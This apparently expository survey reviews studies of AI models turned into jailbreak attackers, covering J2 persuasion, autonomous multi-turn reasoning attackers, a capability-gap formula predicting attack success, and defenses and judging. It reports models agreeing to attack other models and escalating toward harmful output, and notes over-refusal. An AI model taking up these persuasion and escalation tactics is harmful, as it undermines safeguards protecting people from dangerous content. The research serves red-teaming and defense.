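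Human red-teamers did better than the J2 attacker against a stronger defense, RR, which is a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to resist jailbreaks. Li and colleagues' red-teamers jailbroke it on 51.7% of requests, while the J2 attacker using Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 32.5%. The human figure covers 240 requests, some with additional context, so the two request sets are not identical. An automated method called Cascade did better than both, at 83.3%. Gemini's result was still well above those of older automated attacks. Li and colleagues had tried six of these on RR, including PAIR and GCG, and the six combined succeeded on only 8.3% of requests.

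### Refusing to attack and refusing to help

Kritz and colleagues describe J2 as a new kind of failure in safety training. Jailbreaking a model separately for every harmful request is difficult, but an adversary can instead focus on overcoming a model's refusal to help with jailbreaking, then have the converted model attack the target for each request. The target can be another copy of the same model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 91.0% of the requests when attacking itself.

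How much an adversary gains depends on the target. Once persuaded to attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 91.0% of harmful requests against GPT-4o but only 14.5% against itself. The persuasion overcame its refusal to write attacks but did little to weaken its resistance to harmful requests in a fresh conversation. A developer could therefore make a model hard to jailbreak and still leave it usable for attacking other companies' models.

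It is debatable whether agreeing to attack is itself a safety failure. The converted models were told that they were helping to test safety measures, which was true in this study. Models that refused all such requests could not do legitimate red teaming. But a model cannot easily check who is asking, and someone with harmful aims could give it the same reason.

The researchers were more concerned about how far the attackers would go. In one debrief, Gemini described the potential consequences of the target's answer as catastrophic and then planned to push for more. The target in these experiments could only produce text, but if a target could run code or use the internet, a persistent attacker might get it to cause real damage during a test. Kritz and colleagues therefore recommend using J2 attackers only in controlled environments where the target cannot affect anything outside them.

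### How the attackers improved over repeated cycles

No attacker in the revised experiments succeeded in its first cycle. The paper's first version stated only that attackers failed in most first cycles. In its tests on 50 requests, most attackers needed at least six cycles per strategy to be useful.

The attackers probably learned from earlier cycles, because having more chances to get lucky does not by itself explain this pattern. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same chance of success in each of 90 cycles and learned nothing from its failures. To reach 97.5% overall, it would need a chance of about 4% per cycle, and it would then break about eight of the 200 requests in the first cycle. The probability of breaking none would be less than one in a thousand. If some requests were easier than others, early successes should be even more common. A direct test would give the same attacker the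 same number of conversations but delete its memory after each one.

Reasoning models improved faster from cycle to cycle than the other attackers. This would be expected if reasoning helps a model work out why an attempt failed and what to change, which the planning and debrief stages require. Reading the judge's report probably helped too, because it identified what was missing from the target's reply.

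Human-written strategies helped most against the harder target, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly because there was more room for improvement. Against GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on only five of the 200 requests, so extra strategies could have added very little. Human-written strategies also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate considerably against o4-mini, which surprised the researchers. Some of a J2 attacker's success against well-defended models therefore comes from the expertise of the people who wrote its strategies.

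### What the comparison of attackers can establish

The experiments show that frontier models can be persuaded to act as jailbreak attackers. A small team used one saved conversation to turn most of the leading closed models of early 2025 into working attackers, and the best of these jailbroke GPT-4o on nearly every request. The conclusion that persuasion is feasible does not depend on how the researchers chose their settings, because one well-documented success is enough to establish it.

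If the judges are right about the successes, the measured rates are also lower bounds on what these models could achieve as attackers, because a better persuasion conversation, different strategies or a different number of turns might have produced more successes. This matters especially for the attackers that did badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded on at most 20% of the 50 requests in the first version's tests, while the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on almost all of them. The researchers conclude that more capable models make better attackers. This result fits that conclusion, but GPT-4o was also capable and did poorly, possibly because the instructions did not suit it.

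The study cannot isolate the effect of reasoning because the reasoning models were also mostly newer than the others and differed from them in general ability and in how readily they cooperated. An attacker that goes back to refusing uses up its cycles, so the success rates still reflect both willingness and skill.

The number of turns per conversation also varied. The team used two for o3, based on preliminary tests, and six for GPT-4.1, o3-mini and o4-mini. It did not tune the number separately for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but used what had worked best for their predecessors, six and three turns respectively. The number of turns had clearly affected results in the earlier tests, so some models may have been further from their best performance than others. But o3 achieved the best result against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a third as many messages per conversation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet,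 so having more messages does not explain its lead.

A cleaner experiment would run the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows, and keep the persuasion, strategies and number of turns the same. It would also record separately how often the attacker cooperated, because reasoning might affect its willingness to attack. Thinking before answering gives a model more opportunity to plan an attack, but also to reconsider whether to attack at all.

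## Experiments with reasoning models as autonomous attackers

J2 attackers still relied on a good deal of human work. People wrote the persuasive conversation and most of the strategies, and a program led the attacker through up to 90 conversations per request. Hagendorff and colleagues dropped most of this. They gave each attacker one set of written instructions, then let it hold one ten-turn conversation with each target about each request without intervening. Their study appeared as a preprint in August 2025 and in *Nature Communications* in February 2026.

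### One set of instructions

The four attackers were all reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The nine targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 30B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each attacker tried all 70 harmful requests on each target, producing 2,520 conversations and 25,200 target replies. The researchers set the randomness of the models' output to zero and report one conversation for each combination, so the results do not show how much outcomes would vary between runs.

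The researchers generated requests on seven subjects, including cybercrime, poison and weapons, with Grok 3 and checked them by hand. They decided against an existing collection such as AdvBench because they found too many redundant or nonsensical entries in it, although using one would have made comparisons easier. The attacker receives each request in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation starts, and the target never receives the original wording. The conversation opens with a greeting, and the attacker works out how to get from there to the harmful request.

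In the system prompt, the researchers gave the attackers a goal, told them the attack would run over several turns, suggested persuasive techniques and advised them on handling refusals. They had refined this prompt through extensive testing. A brief order to jailbreak the target, without this guidance, did not appear to work. The attackers used flattery or rapport-building in 84.75% of their messages, an educational or research context in 68.56% and a hypothetical situation in 65.67%. They added little to the techniques suggested in the system prompt.

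The attackers therefore chose for themselves when to use a technique, how quickly to escalate and how to respond to a refusal, but people had supplied most of the techniques. GOAT's attacker also works from a supplied list, so the two methods are more alike than the researchers suggest when they contrast them. The researchers also write that the complex scaffolds of earlier work are no longer necessary, but they did not run any earlier method on their 70 requests, so the study cannot show whether a scaffold would have done better.

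The researchers left the system prompt, the requests and the conversations out of the journal article but share them with other researchers who ask. The earlier preprint disclosed more, including one complete example conversation. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

### How the judges scored replies

Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, rated every reply for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 meant that a layperson could follow the reply's instructions. The researchers averaged the three ratings and counted a reply as a jailbreak only if the average was 5, so all three models apparently had to give it a 5.

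Requiring several judges to agree that an attack succeeded can greatly change its measured success rate. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rescored five multi-turn attacks, counting a success only when all three judges agreed. Against GPT-4o, the success rate of X-Teaming, in which several models plan and revise an attack together, fell from 87.9% of requests to 72.6%. Foot-in-the-Door, which builds up from small requests, fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Requiring unanimity protects against a lenient judge, but it misses successes that only two of the three judges recognise.

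The judges in the reasoning-model study agreed well on roughly how harmful a reply was but less well on its exact score. Their intraclass correlation, which gives credit for near agreement, averaged 0.883 out of 1. Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.516. Kappa matters more for the headline jailbreak figure, because a reply rated four by one judge and five by the others does not count as a jailbreak.

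The three researchers also scored 100 randomly chosen replies themselves, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.925 with those of the judge models. The share of replies with the maximum score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for those about cybercrime, so the sample probably contained only a handful of them. The check is therefore weaker evidence for the boundary between four and five than for the scale as a whole.

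Some models had several roles. Grok 3 wrote the requests, served as a target and judged the replies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge. If a jailbreak counted only when all three judges scored it five, one biased judge could not produce a success alone, but could block one. None of the judges could establish whether the instructions would work. The researchers verified only some of the replies, and a detailed answer may contain invented steps.

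### What the 97.14% contains

The headline figure pools all 36 attacker-target pairings. With ten replies per conversation, each request had 360 chances to produce a maximum score, and 68 of the 70 requests did so at least once. The figure for each attacker pools its results across the nine targets.

| Attacker | Requests broken on at least one target | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|
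| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.00% (63 of 70) | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% (61) | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% (50) | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% (9) | 0.550 | 2,003 |

R1 and Grok 3 Mini differed by only two requests. The preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues gives 95% confidence intervals of about 81% to 95% for R1 and 77% to 93% for Grok 3 Mini, so the study does not show which was better. Qwen3 235B was clearly the worst. The targets refused in about 32% of their replies to it, compared with 13% for Gemini.

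The targets differed even more than the attackers. These figures pool the four attackers.

| Target | Requests broken by at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

Claude refused in 50.18% of its replies and DeepSeek-V3 in 4.18%. Some of the more compliant targets instead added disclaimers, for example that an answer was fictional or for educational purposes, but these don't make the instructions any less usable. Grok 3 added them in 60.29% of its replies.

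The preprint's appendix reports the highest harm score in each conversation, averaged over the 70 requests for each pairing of attacker and target. R1, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini often averaged above 4.5 against targets such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 235B rarely averaged above 2 against any target.

The pooled rates also limit each pairing's success rate, because one attacker cannot break more of a target's requests than all four together. No attacker can have exceeded 2.86% against Claude, and Qwen3 235B cannot have exceeded 12.86% against any target. These pairings and those with Llama 3.1 70B or o4-mini as the target make up half of the 36, and none of them succeeded on more than about a third of the requests. Across all 36 pairings, the same limit means the average success rate was at most 47%. The true average is probably well below that, since it would reach 47% only if different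 attackers' successes overlapped as much as possible.

Pooling the successes of even a few attacker models raises the success rate quickly. *SoK* (2025), a survey that also tests attacks and defenses, ran one attack method on Qwen3 8B with four models writing the attack material. The best model succeeded in 61% of 100 attempts, while in 88% at least one of the four succeeded. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 shared only 18 successes. A developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible therefore has good reason to use several attackers.

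Under the maximum-score rule, by contrast, a single pairing's success rate may understate how much harmful material the target produced, because the rule ignores harmful replies that fell just short of the maximum. No single attacker got maximum-score replies from GPT-4o on more than 61.43% of requests. If the highest scores in a pairing with that rate averaged 4.5 across all requests, the conversations without a maximum-score reply must still have peaked at about 3.7 on average.

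### How the attackers stopped or failed

R1 often stopped attacking once it had succeeded. After identifying the target's output as harmful, it sometimes refused to continue, citing ethical or safety concerns. At other times it began summarising the target's answers, and the harm scores fell. Gemini usually concluded that it had enough information, thanked the target and requested nothing further. Grok 3 Mini, by contrast, kept requesting deeper explanations and practical applications, and the harm scores stayed high or continued to rise.

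These habits explain why R1 broke slightly more requests than Grok 3 Mini but had a lower average harm score. The success rate depends on the worst reply in a conversation, whereas the average covers all ten, including those after the attacker has stopped trying. A refusal after a maximum-score reply therefore doesn't affect the success rate, but stopping before such a reply lowers it. Hagendorff and colleagues think that stopping early typically kept Gemini's conversations from reaching the maximum, so its 71.43% success rate may reflect when it stopped as much as how persuasive it was.

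Qwen3 235B failed in two ways. It often revealed its planned questions or its strategy to the target, despite instructions in the system prompt not to, and the target could then recognise the attack. It also confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak, which steered the conversation towards safe subjects.

The first of these failures depends partly on the setup. Rahman and colleagues, who found that only the Qwen 3 family cooperated consistently as attackers, had the attacker write its plan and its next message in separate fields. The target receives only the message, so it doesn't see a plan written in the correct field. They may have used Qwen 3 models other than Qwen3 235B, but the contrast suggests that Qwen3 235B's low score is partly due to a setup in which it had to keep its plan out of its messages without separate fields.

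R1 was one of the two best attackers here but had failed as a J2 attacker a few months earlier. Kritz and colleagues examined its reasoning and found that it had misread the task as a request to carry out the harmful request itself, and so refused. They suspected that R1 needed different instructions from the ones they had developed with Claude, and its later success supports that explanation. OpenAI's o3 did work as a J2 attacker, but it also tended to refuse late, after the target had already replied.

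The two studies differed in many ways, possibly including the version of R1, so they do not show which change in the instructions mattered. They do show that a model's refusal to attack under one prompt is weak evidence of what it will do under another. A developer testing whether its model can serve as an attacker would need to try several sets of instructions and check whether any refusal comes before or after the model has done damage.

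### Whether reasoning is essential

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. In the first, they put each request directly to the targets. The average harm score was below 0.5, and DeepSeek-V3 had the most maximum scores, on three of the 70 requests (4.28%). The conversations clearly made a large difference for most targets. They may not have increased the number of maximum scores for Claude, which had two across four attackers, because direct requests could have produced as many.

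The comparison still favors the attackers, because a direct request gave the target one chance to produce harmful content and each attack gave it ten. Chouldechova and colleagues showed with Llama 2 that repeating a plain request can elicit harmful content surprisingly often. A closer comparison would have used ten rewordings of each request, without any planned conversation.

The second control used DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, as the attacker. The researchers chose it because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse, and they gave it the same system prompt. Against the nine targets, only four of 900 replies received the maximum score, and the average score was 0.885. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that advanced reasoning is "indeed essential" for high success rates.

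One strength of this comparison is that DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two are much more alike than most pairs of attackers. R1's average harm score was about twice V3's. With V3 as the attacker, 0.44% of replies received the maximum score, compared with at least 2.31% for every subject in the main experiment.

V3's four maximum scores in 900 replies cannot be compared directly with R1's 90%, which is a share of requests. With nine targets and ten turns each, 900 replies correspond to ten requests. The four maximum scores must have fallen on between one and four of those requests, for a pooled success rate between 10% and 40%. V3 was therefore a much weaker attacker than R1, though perhaps not as weak as it looks from the count of four in 900.

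V3 may even have been a better attacker than Qwen3 235B, one of the reasoning models. Its average harm score was 0.885, compared with Qwen3 235B's 0.55, although V3's figure covers fewer requests. Reasoning training is evidently not enough to make a good attacker. It is harder to tell whether it is necessary, because the experiment included only one non-reasoning model and the researchers had refined their instructions for reasoning models. GPT-4o's poor start as a J2 attacker shows how much unsuitable instructions can reduce a model's performance.

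Switching reasoning on and off in a single model avoids most of these problems. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary et al., 2025) did this with Qwen3 8B, using it to attack AI agents, which use tools such as email and web search. The attacker rewrote test scenarios to make the agents do something harmful. The table shows the share of scenarios that succeeded.

| Model behind the target agent | Attacker without reasoning | Attacker with reasoning |
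|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 20.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 25.5% |
| o4-mini | 23.3% | 36.8% |

Reasoning helped against all three agents, raising the success rate by between a quarter and more than a half. Even without reasoning, the attacker achieved most of its success. The exact gains may not carry over, because manipulating an agent through a scenario is a different task from leading a chatbot through ten turns, and a small model may benefit from reasoning more or less than a large one.

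How an attacker reasons also affects its success. Zhou and colleagues found R1's reasoning long and repetitive, and they improved its attacks by making it work through four steps: understand the scenario, explain the earlier failures, choose a strategy and decide how to apply it. They then trained Qwen3 8B on R1's successful attacks in this format and used reinforcement learning to reward success. This training made a bigger difference than switching reasoning on. It more than doubled the small model's success rate and took it past R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

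Models without reasoning can also be very effective attackers when a program handles the search. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) used a search procedure to attack Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model with AdvBench requests. With DeepSeek's ordinary chat model as the attacker, the procedure succeeded on 100% of the requests against each target. It succeeded on 96% to 100% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 94% to 96% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper attributes these results to the range of strategies in the search, and the small differences between attackers support that explanation. GPT-3.5 had come last of three attackers in PAIR, where it had to find its own improvements.

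An attacker model's willingness to cooperate can also matter more than its ability. *SoK* reports an experiment in which the old Vicuna-13B was the best attacker, succeeding in 61% of attempts with no refusals, while GPT-5.2 succeeded in 42%. GPT-5.2's 14% refusal rate explains only part of the gap, because it succeeded just 48.8% of the time when it cooperated. The models wrote only one component of the attack, so there was little for a stronger model to plan.

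These experiments show that an attacker can reach a high success rate without being able to reason. They suggest that reasoning is valuable when the attacker has to plan a conversation and adapt it with little outside help, as in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiments. The J2 results also support this, since reasoning models learned faster from failed cycles, but human-written strategies made other models strong attackers too. When a program already supplies the strategies, records what has failed and selects what to try next, the attacker has less to plan.

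### A defense attached to every message

The researchers also tested a simple defense. They attached a fixed instruction, which the attacker could not remove, to every message the target received. It told the target to refuse firmly if any earlier message had requested, encouraged or escalated towards harmful behaviour. This addresses the main weakness that gradual attacks exploit by directing the target to consider the whole conversation instead of only the latest, harmless-looking question.

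With the defense in place, R1 as the attacker and ten randomly chosen requests, five of 900 replies received the maximum score. The average harm score was 0.855, compared with 1.844 without the defense. The average of the highest scores fell proportionally less, from 4.019 to 2.552, so the targets still gave partly harmful answers in many conversations. The five maximum scores could have come from as many as five of the ten requests, which would be a pooled success rate of 50%. The figures without the defense appear to cover all 70 requests, so the choice of ten could explain part of the difference.

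R1 was not warned about the defense or told how to deal with it. Rahman and colleagues also tested protecting the target with instructions, which had a smaller effect, reducing the average success rate of an existing multi-turn attack from 89.6% to 60.8%. They then built an attacker for use against protected targets. It records what triggered a refusal, returns to an earlier point in the conversation and tries another route. This attacker outperformed the earlier multi-turn methods on nine protected models. The studies used different protections and attacks, but a defense that works against an unprepared attacker may work less well once attackers adapt to it.

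Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the defense would inconvenience ordinary users, since they did not test it on harmless conversations. A user who pastes in a threatening message and asks how to report it might get a refusal, and so might someone whose early question about poisons sounded more harmful than it was. Because the rule applies to everything earlier in the conversation, one misunderstanding could spoil all the answers that follow. The researchers also considered using judge models to screen every reply, but expected that to be too slow and expensive.

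### The claim of an alignment regression

Hagendorff and colleagues call their broader conclusion "alignment regression". They argue that each generation of models reasons better and can therefore do more to defeat the safety training of earlier, less capable models, so progress in AI could weaken the safety of models already in use. They write in the introduction that their results foreshadow this regression, but in the discussion they write that the study documents it.

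The study used four attackers released in the first half of 2025 and did not test an older generation of attackers on the same targets. The DeepSeek-V3 control only compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one. The results are therefore compatible with a regression, but they do not show whether attacks became more successful over time.

Newer targets were not consistently more resistant. Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, was the most resistant, but Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, came second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, both from 2025, were among the easiest to break. How each company trained its models probably mattered more than when it released them. Attack success did not consistently rise with the attacker's capability either, since Qwen3 235B was a capable reasoning model but performed worst.

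The claim also combines two predictions. The first is that a fixed model becomes easier to break as attackers improve. This is plausible, and it matters for open-weight models because people can keep using old copies indefinitely, whereas a company can update or retire a model it runs on its own servers. The second is that safety declines across all models, which would require attackers to improve faster than the defenses of new models.

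Kritz and colleagues had models released at different times attack copies of themselves on 50 requests. Over 12 months of releases, the success rates rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. An alignment regression would produce this pattern if attacking skill grew faster than resistance. The rates could also have risen because newer models were more willing to attack.

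A newer target can be much harder to break. Zhang and colleagues ran the same five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-5, with equal limits on the number of messages and three judges who had to agree. The most successful attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 67.3% of requests, compared with 25.2% for the most successful attack on GPT-5. Some of that improvement may come from safety filters and monitoring around GPT-5 rather than the model's own training, though an outside attacker has to get past both.

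## Attack success across more than 600 attacker-target pairs

The studies in the previous two sections each used a few attackers, which differed in age, instructions and willingness to cooperate as well as in ability. Panfilov and colleagues tested 22 attackers against 29 targets, or 638 pairs, to find out whether the difference in general ability between two models predicts how often one can jailbreak the other. They unlocked the attackers to reduce the differences in willingness. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, covered more than 500 pairs. The researchers extended it in February 2026 and presented it that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

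### How the comparison worked

All the attackers were open-weight models, ranging in size from half a billion parameters to 72 billion (Qwen 2.5 72B). The targets, which included closed frontier models, kept their original safety training.

Each attacker tried to elicit the first 50 HarmBench behaviours from each target, using four attack methods, including PAIR and Crescendo. The success rate for each pair is the highest ASR@25 among the four methods.

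Each pairing's success rate is imprecise because it is based on 50 requests. If an attacker's true success rate against a target were 50%, chance alone could put the measured rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The trends are much more reliable because they draw on hundreds of pairings, but those pairings are not independent. They all use the same 50 requests, and any conclusion about what makes a good attacker is based on 22 models, several from the same families.

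The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on 14 academic subjects, with up to ten answers per question. The test involves no persuasion or harmful requests, so its scores may not predict success at either attack or defense.

### Stronger attackers and tougher targets

An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose roughly linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, while a target's average vulnerability fell as its own score rose. In individual pairings, success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

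Averaging across targets can turn a sharp drop in attack success into a straight line. Suppose an attacker succeeds against nearly every target that scores below it and almost none that score above it. As the attacker's score rises, it passes the targets one at a time, and each one adds a similar amount to its average success rate. If the targets' scores are spread fairly evenly, that average rises steadily.

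Kritz and colleagues had already concluded from their J2 experiments that more capable models make better attackers, but their attackers could go back to refusing partway through. Unlocking the attackers makes it harder to attribute the pattern to refusals alone. However, the smallest models often wrote incoherent text after unlocking, and that damage could explain part of the upward trend.

Among the targets, the early Llama 2 models were clear exceptions. They were much harder to break than expected from their modest MMLU-Pro scores, probably because Meta trained them to refuse very readily. Developers can evidently make a weak model robust, at least if they accept that it will also refuse many harmless requests. The general trend among targets may therefore depend partly on how much safety training developers give their more capable models.

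*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* supports this reading. In it, Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth studied attacks on language models doing classification tasks and found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. They compared models by size rather than MMLU-Pro score, and classifying text is simpler than answering questions. Still, the result makes it doubtful that capability alone makes a target harder to jailbreak. More plausibly, capable models are harder to jailbreak because they learn more from safety training or receive more of it.

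### Social science and persuasion

Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their MMLU-Pro scores in the social sciences than in other subjects. Panfilov and colleagues connect this to persuasion. An attacker has to anticipate how the target will respond to an argument, and knowledge of human behaviour may help because the target learned from human writing. The researchers recommend that developers measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities, which could make the models more effective attackers.

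The correlation is only indirect evidence for this explanation. Multiple-choice psychology questions test whether a model knows a finding or can apply it, and a model could answer them well but argue badly. Scores on different subjects also tend to rise together, which makes them hard to separate with only 22 attackers. With 22 models, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.96. Comparing two subjects on the same models is more precise than this interval suggests, but small differences between their correlations would still mean little.

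Researchers could test this more directly by training a cooperative attacker to be more persuasive, without teaching it to jailbreak, and checking whether its success rate rises. If it does, developers could monitor models' persuasiveness as an early warning of attacking skill. If not, the social-science scores probably reflect some broader ability with language.

### What a better judge changed

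In an attack such as PAIR, the judge's scores guide the attacker's next attempt and are used to pick the most successful attempt at the end. In tests with different judges, a more capable judge was better at picking out a successful attempt, but it did not raise ASR@25.

The two measures differ because ASR@25 counts a request as broken if any of the 25 attempts succeeds. If three attempts worked, a weak judge might still choose one of the 22 failures as the best, while a strong judge would choose one of the three successes. ASR@25 would be the same in both cases. The judge's choice matters mainly to someone who can use only one of the prompts, for example because each use against the real target risks detection.

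More accurate scores did not raise ASR@25, as they should have if they had also helped the attacker write better prompts. This suggests that the attacker's own ability was the main limit. A developer searching for weaknesses could therefore use a cheap judge during the search, as long as a more reliable judge or a person checked all the attempts afterwards.

The result may not extend to methods that give the attacker richer feedback. In the J2 experiments, the judge wrote a report on what was missing from the target's reply. An attacker can learn more from such a report than from even an accurate numerical score.

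### Deriving the curve

Panfilov and colleagues turned the trends into a formula that predicts the success rate for a given pairing. A formula based on the plain difference between two test scores would treat a rise from 50% to 55% the same as a rise from 90% to 95%, although the first reduces a model's errors by a tenth and the second halves them. A straight line would also eventually predict success rates below 0% or above 100%.

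The logit scale deals with both problems. For a score p, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, here the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1 and a logit of 0. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9 and a logit of about 2.20, and 0.95 has odds of 19 and a logit of about 2.94. On the logit scale, the step from 0.90 to 0.95 is as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.68.

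The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

It is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line to the attackers' success rates, also on the logit scale:

logit(ASR) = kδ + b.

The slope, k, measures how strongly success depends on the gap. The intercept, b, sets the level of success when the two models have equal scores. Applying the inverse of the logit, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), to both sides gives the predicted success rate:

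ASR = σ(kδ + b).

Across the targets, the median slope was 1.73 and the median intercept −0.79. The formula becomes easier to interpret in terms of odds. Raising e to the power of each side of the fitted line gives

odds of success = 0.45 × (attacker's odds ÷ target's odds)^1.73,

where 0.45 is e^(−0.79). Doubling the attacker's odds on the test, with the target unchanged, therefore multiplies the odds of a successful jailbreak by about 3.3.

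The negative intercept gives the target an advantage when the models are equally capable. At a gap of zero, the predicted success rate is σ(−0.79), or 31%. To reach a predicted success rate of 50%, the attacker needs a gap of 0.79 ÷ 1.73, or about 0.46, which means its odds on the test must be about 1.6 times the target's. Against a target that scores 0.80, it would need a score of about 0.86.

### A worked example

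An attacker that scores 0.898 is a useful example because 89.8% is the usual estimate of expert human performance on MMLU, the older test from which MMLU-Pro developed. Its logit is 2.18. Against a target that scores 0.62, with a logit of 0.49, the calculation is

δ = 2.18 − 0.49 = 1.69

kδ + b = 1.73 × 1.69 − 0.79 = 2.13

ASR = σ(2.13) = 89%.

If the target also scores 0.898, the gap is zero and the prediction falls to 31%. If the target scores 0.95, the gap is −0.77 and the prediction is 11%. The table below shows the same calculation for other combinations.

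| Attacker's score | Target at 0.40 | Target at 0.62 | Target at 0.898 | Target at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.62 | 68% | 31% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 0.898 | 98% | 89% | 31% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 97% | 63% | 31% |

After unlocking, Mixtral scored 40% and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 62%, so the first two rows roughly represent these attackers. According to the curve, an attacker like Mixtral would be almost useless against a target that scores 0.898. A researcher who relied on such an attacker could conclude that the target was very safe, even though an attacker as capable as the target would succeed on nearly a third of the requests.

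### What the curve predicts for a race

The formula depends only on the gap between the two models, so predicted success stays the same if attackers and targets gain equally on the logit scale, however fast they improve. For example, the predicted rate is 31% for both a matched pair at 0.62 and a matched pair at 0.95.

Equal gains in percentage points can lower an attacker's predicted success rate. If an attacker improves from 0.80 to 0.85 and its target improves from 0.90 to 0.95, the predicted rate falls from 10% to 5%, because the target has halved its errors while the attacker has reduced its own by only a quarter.

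An attacker whose ability stays fixed becomes less effective as targets improve. One that stays at 0.898 would succeed on 64% of requests against a target at 0.80, but on 11% against one at 0.95 and 2% against one at 0.98. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that human red-teamers, whose abilities are roughly fixed, may become ineffective against future models. This forecast applies best to people working alone. Red-teamers who use a language model to plan and write attacks, as Scale AI's team did when a J2 attacker helped with strategies and code, also benefit as attacker models improve.

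An unchanged target becomes easier to jailbreak as attackers improve. Against a model with a score of 0.62, an equally capable attacker would succeed on 31% of requests, an attacker at 0.75 on 57%, and one at 0.898 on 89%. This affects old copies of open-weight models and any company that builds a product on one version of a model and never updates it. More capable open-weight models also increase the risk to existing systems, since anyone can bypass their safeguards and use them to attack.

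The formula can also describe attackers that lag behind targets. Suppose both sides gain r logits a year and the best available attackers are T years behind the newest targets. The gap is then −rT, and the predicted success rate is

ASR = σ(b − krT).

If capability grows by one logit a year, attackers that lag three months behind new targets have a predicted success rate of 23%, and those that lag six months behind have a rate of 16%. These rates stay constant as long as the lag and the pace of growth do. But each target gets easier to attack after its release. If attackers were equally capable at release, their predicted success rate against that target would rise from 31% to 72% within a year. The best new models could therefore remain about as resistant as their predecessors were at launch, while older models still in use became steadily less safe.

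The curve therefore supports Hagendorff and colleagues' claim of alignment regression for older models, but it predicts that new models will become less resistant to attack only if attackers gain more on the logit scale than targets do.

All these predictions treat k and b as constants, but the data compare different models at roughly one time, not over many years of development. If developers invested less in safety training as their models became more capable, b could rise, and predicted success would go up even if the gap stayed the same.

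### Where the curve is weakest

The data include no frontier models as attackers. The closed targets supplied many pairings in which the target was much stronger than the attacker, so the curve is well grounded for those cases, but it is less so when both models are very capable. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.62 after unlocking, far below an attacker at 0.898. The worked example assumes that a given gap has the same effect at any level, so that an attacker at 0.95 does as well against a target at 0.89 as one at 0.62 does against one at 0.40.

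The J2 experiments had already tested frontier models as attackers, and their results fit this assumption poorly. When a model attacks a copy of itself, the gap is zero, so the curve predicts 31% success for every model. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against itself on 91.0% of requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against itself on 14.5%. The J2 attackers had many more attempts and a different judge, so neither figure should match 31% closely. But Gemini and Claude were tested under similar conditions, and the curve doesn't explain such a large difference between them.

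Much of the difference probably comes from safety training, which varies by target and so can't be captured by a median intercept. If a developer's training lowered b from −0.79 to −2.79, the predicted success rate at a gap of zero would fall from 31% to 6%. An attacker would need an additional gap of about 1.2 logits to compensate, so a target with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.40 would be as hard to break as a typical one at 0.68. A buyer comparing two models' resistance to jailbreaks would learn more from testing them than from their MMLU-Pro scores.

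*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences among newer frontier models. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and xAI's Grok 4.20 as both attackers and targets. The attacker had five turns to get the target to write a persuasive essay against a scientific or historical consensus. The six subjects were creationism, a flat earth, climate denial, vaccine safety, racial differences in intelligence and Holocaust denial. Each attacker received a short general instruction and chose its own arguments. The researchers ran every combination of attacker, target and subject ten times. The table shows the share of conversations in which the target wrote such an essay.

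| Attacker | Grok as target | Qwen as target | Opus as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

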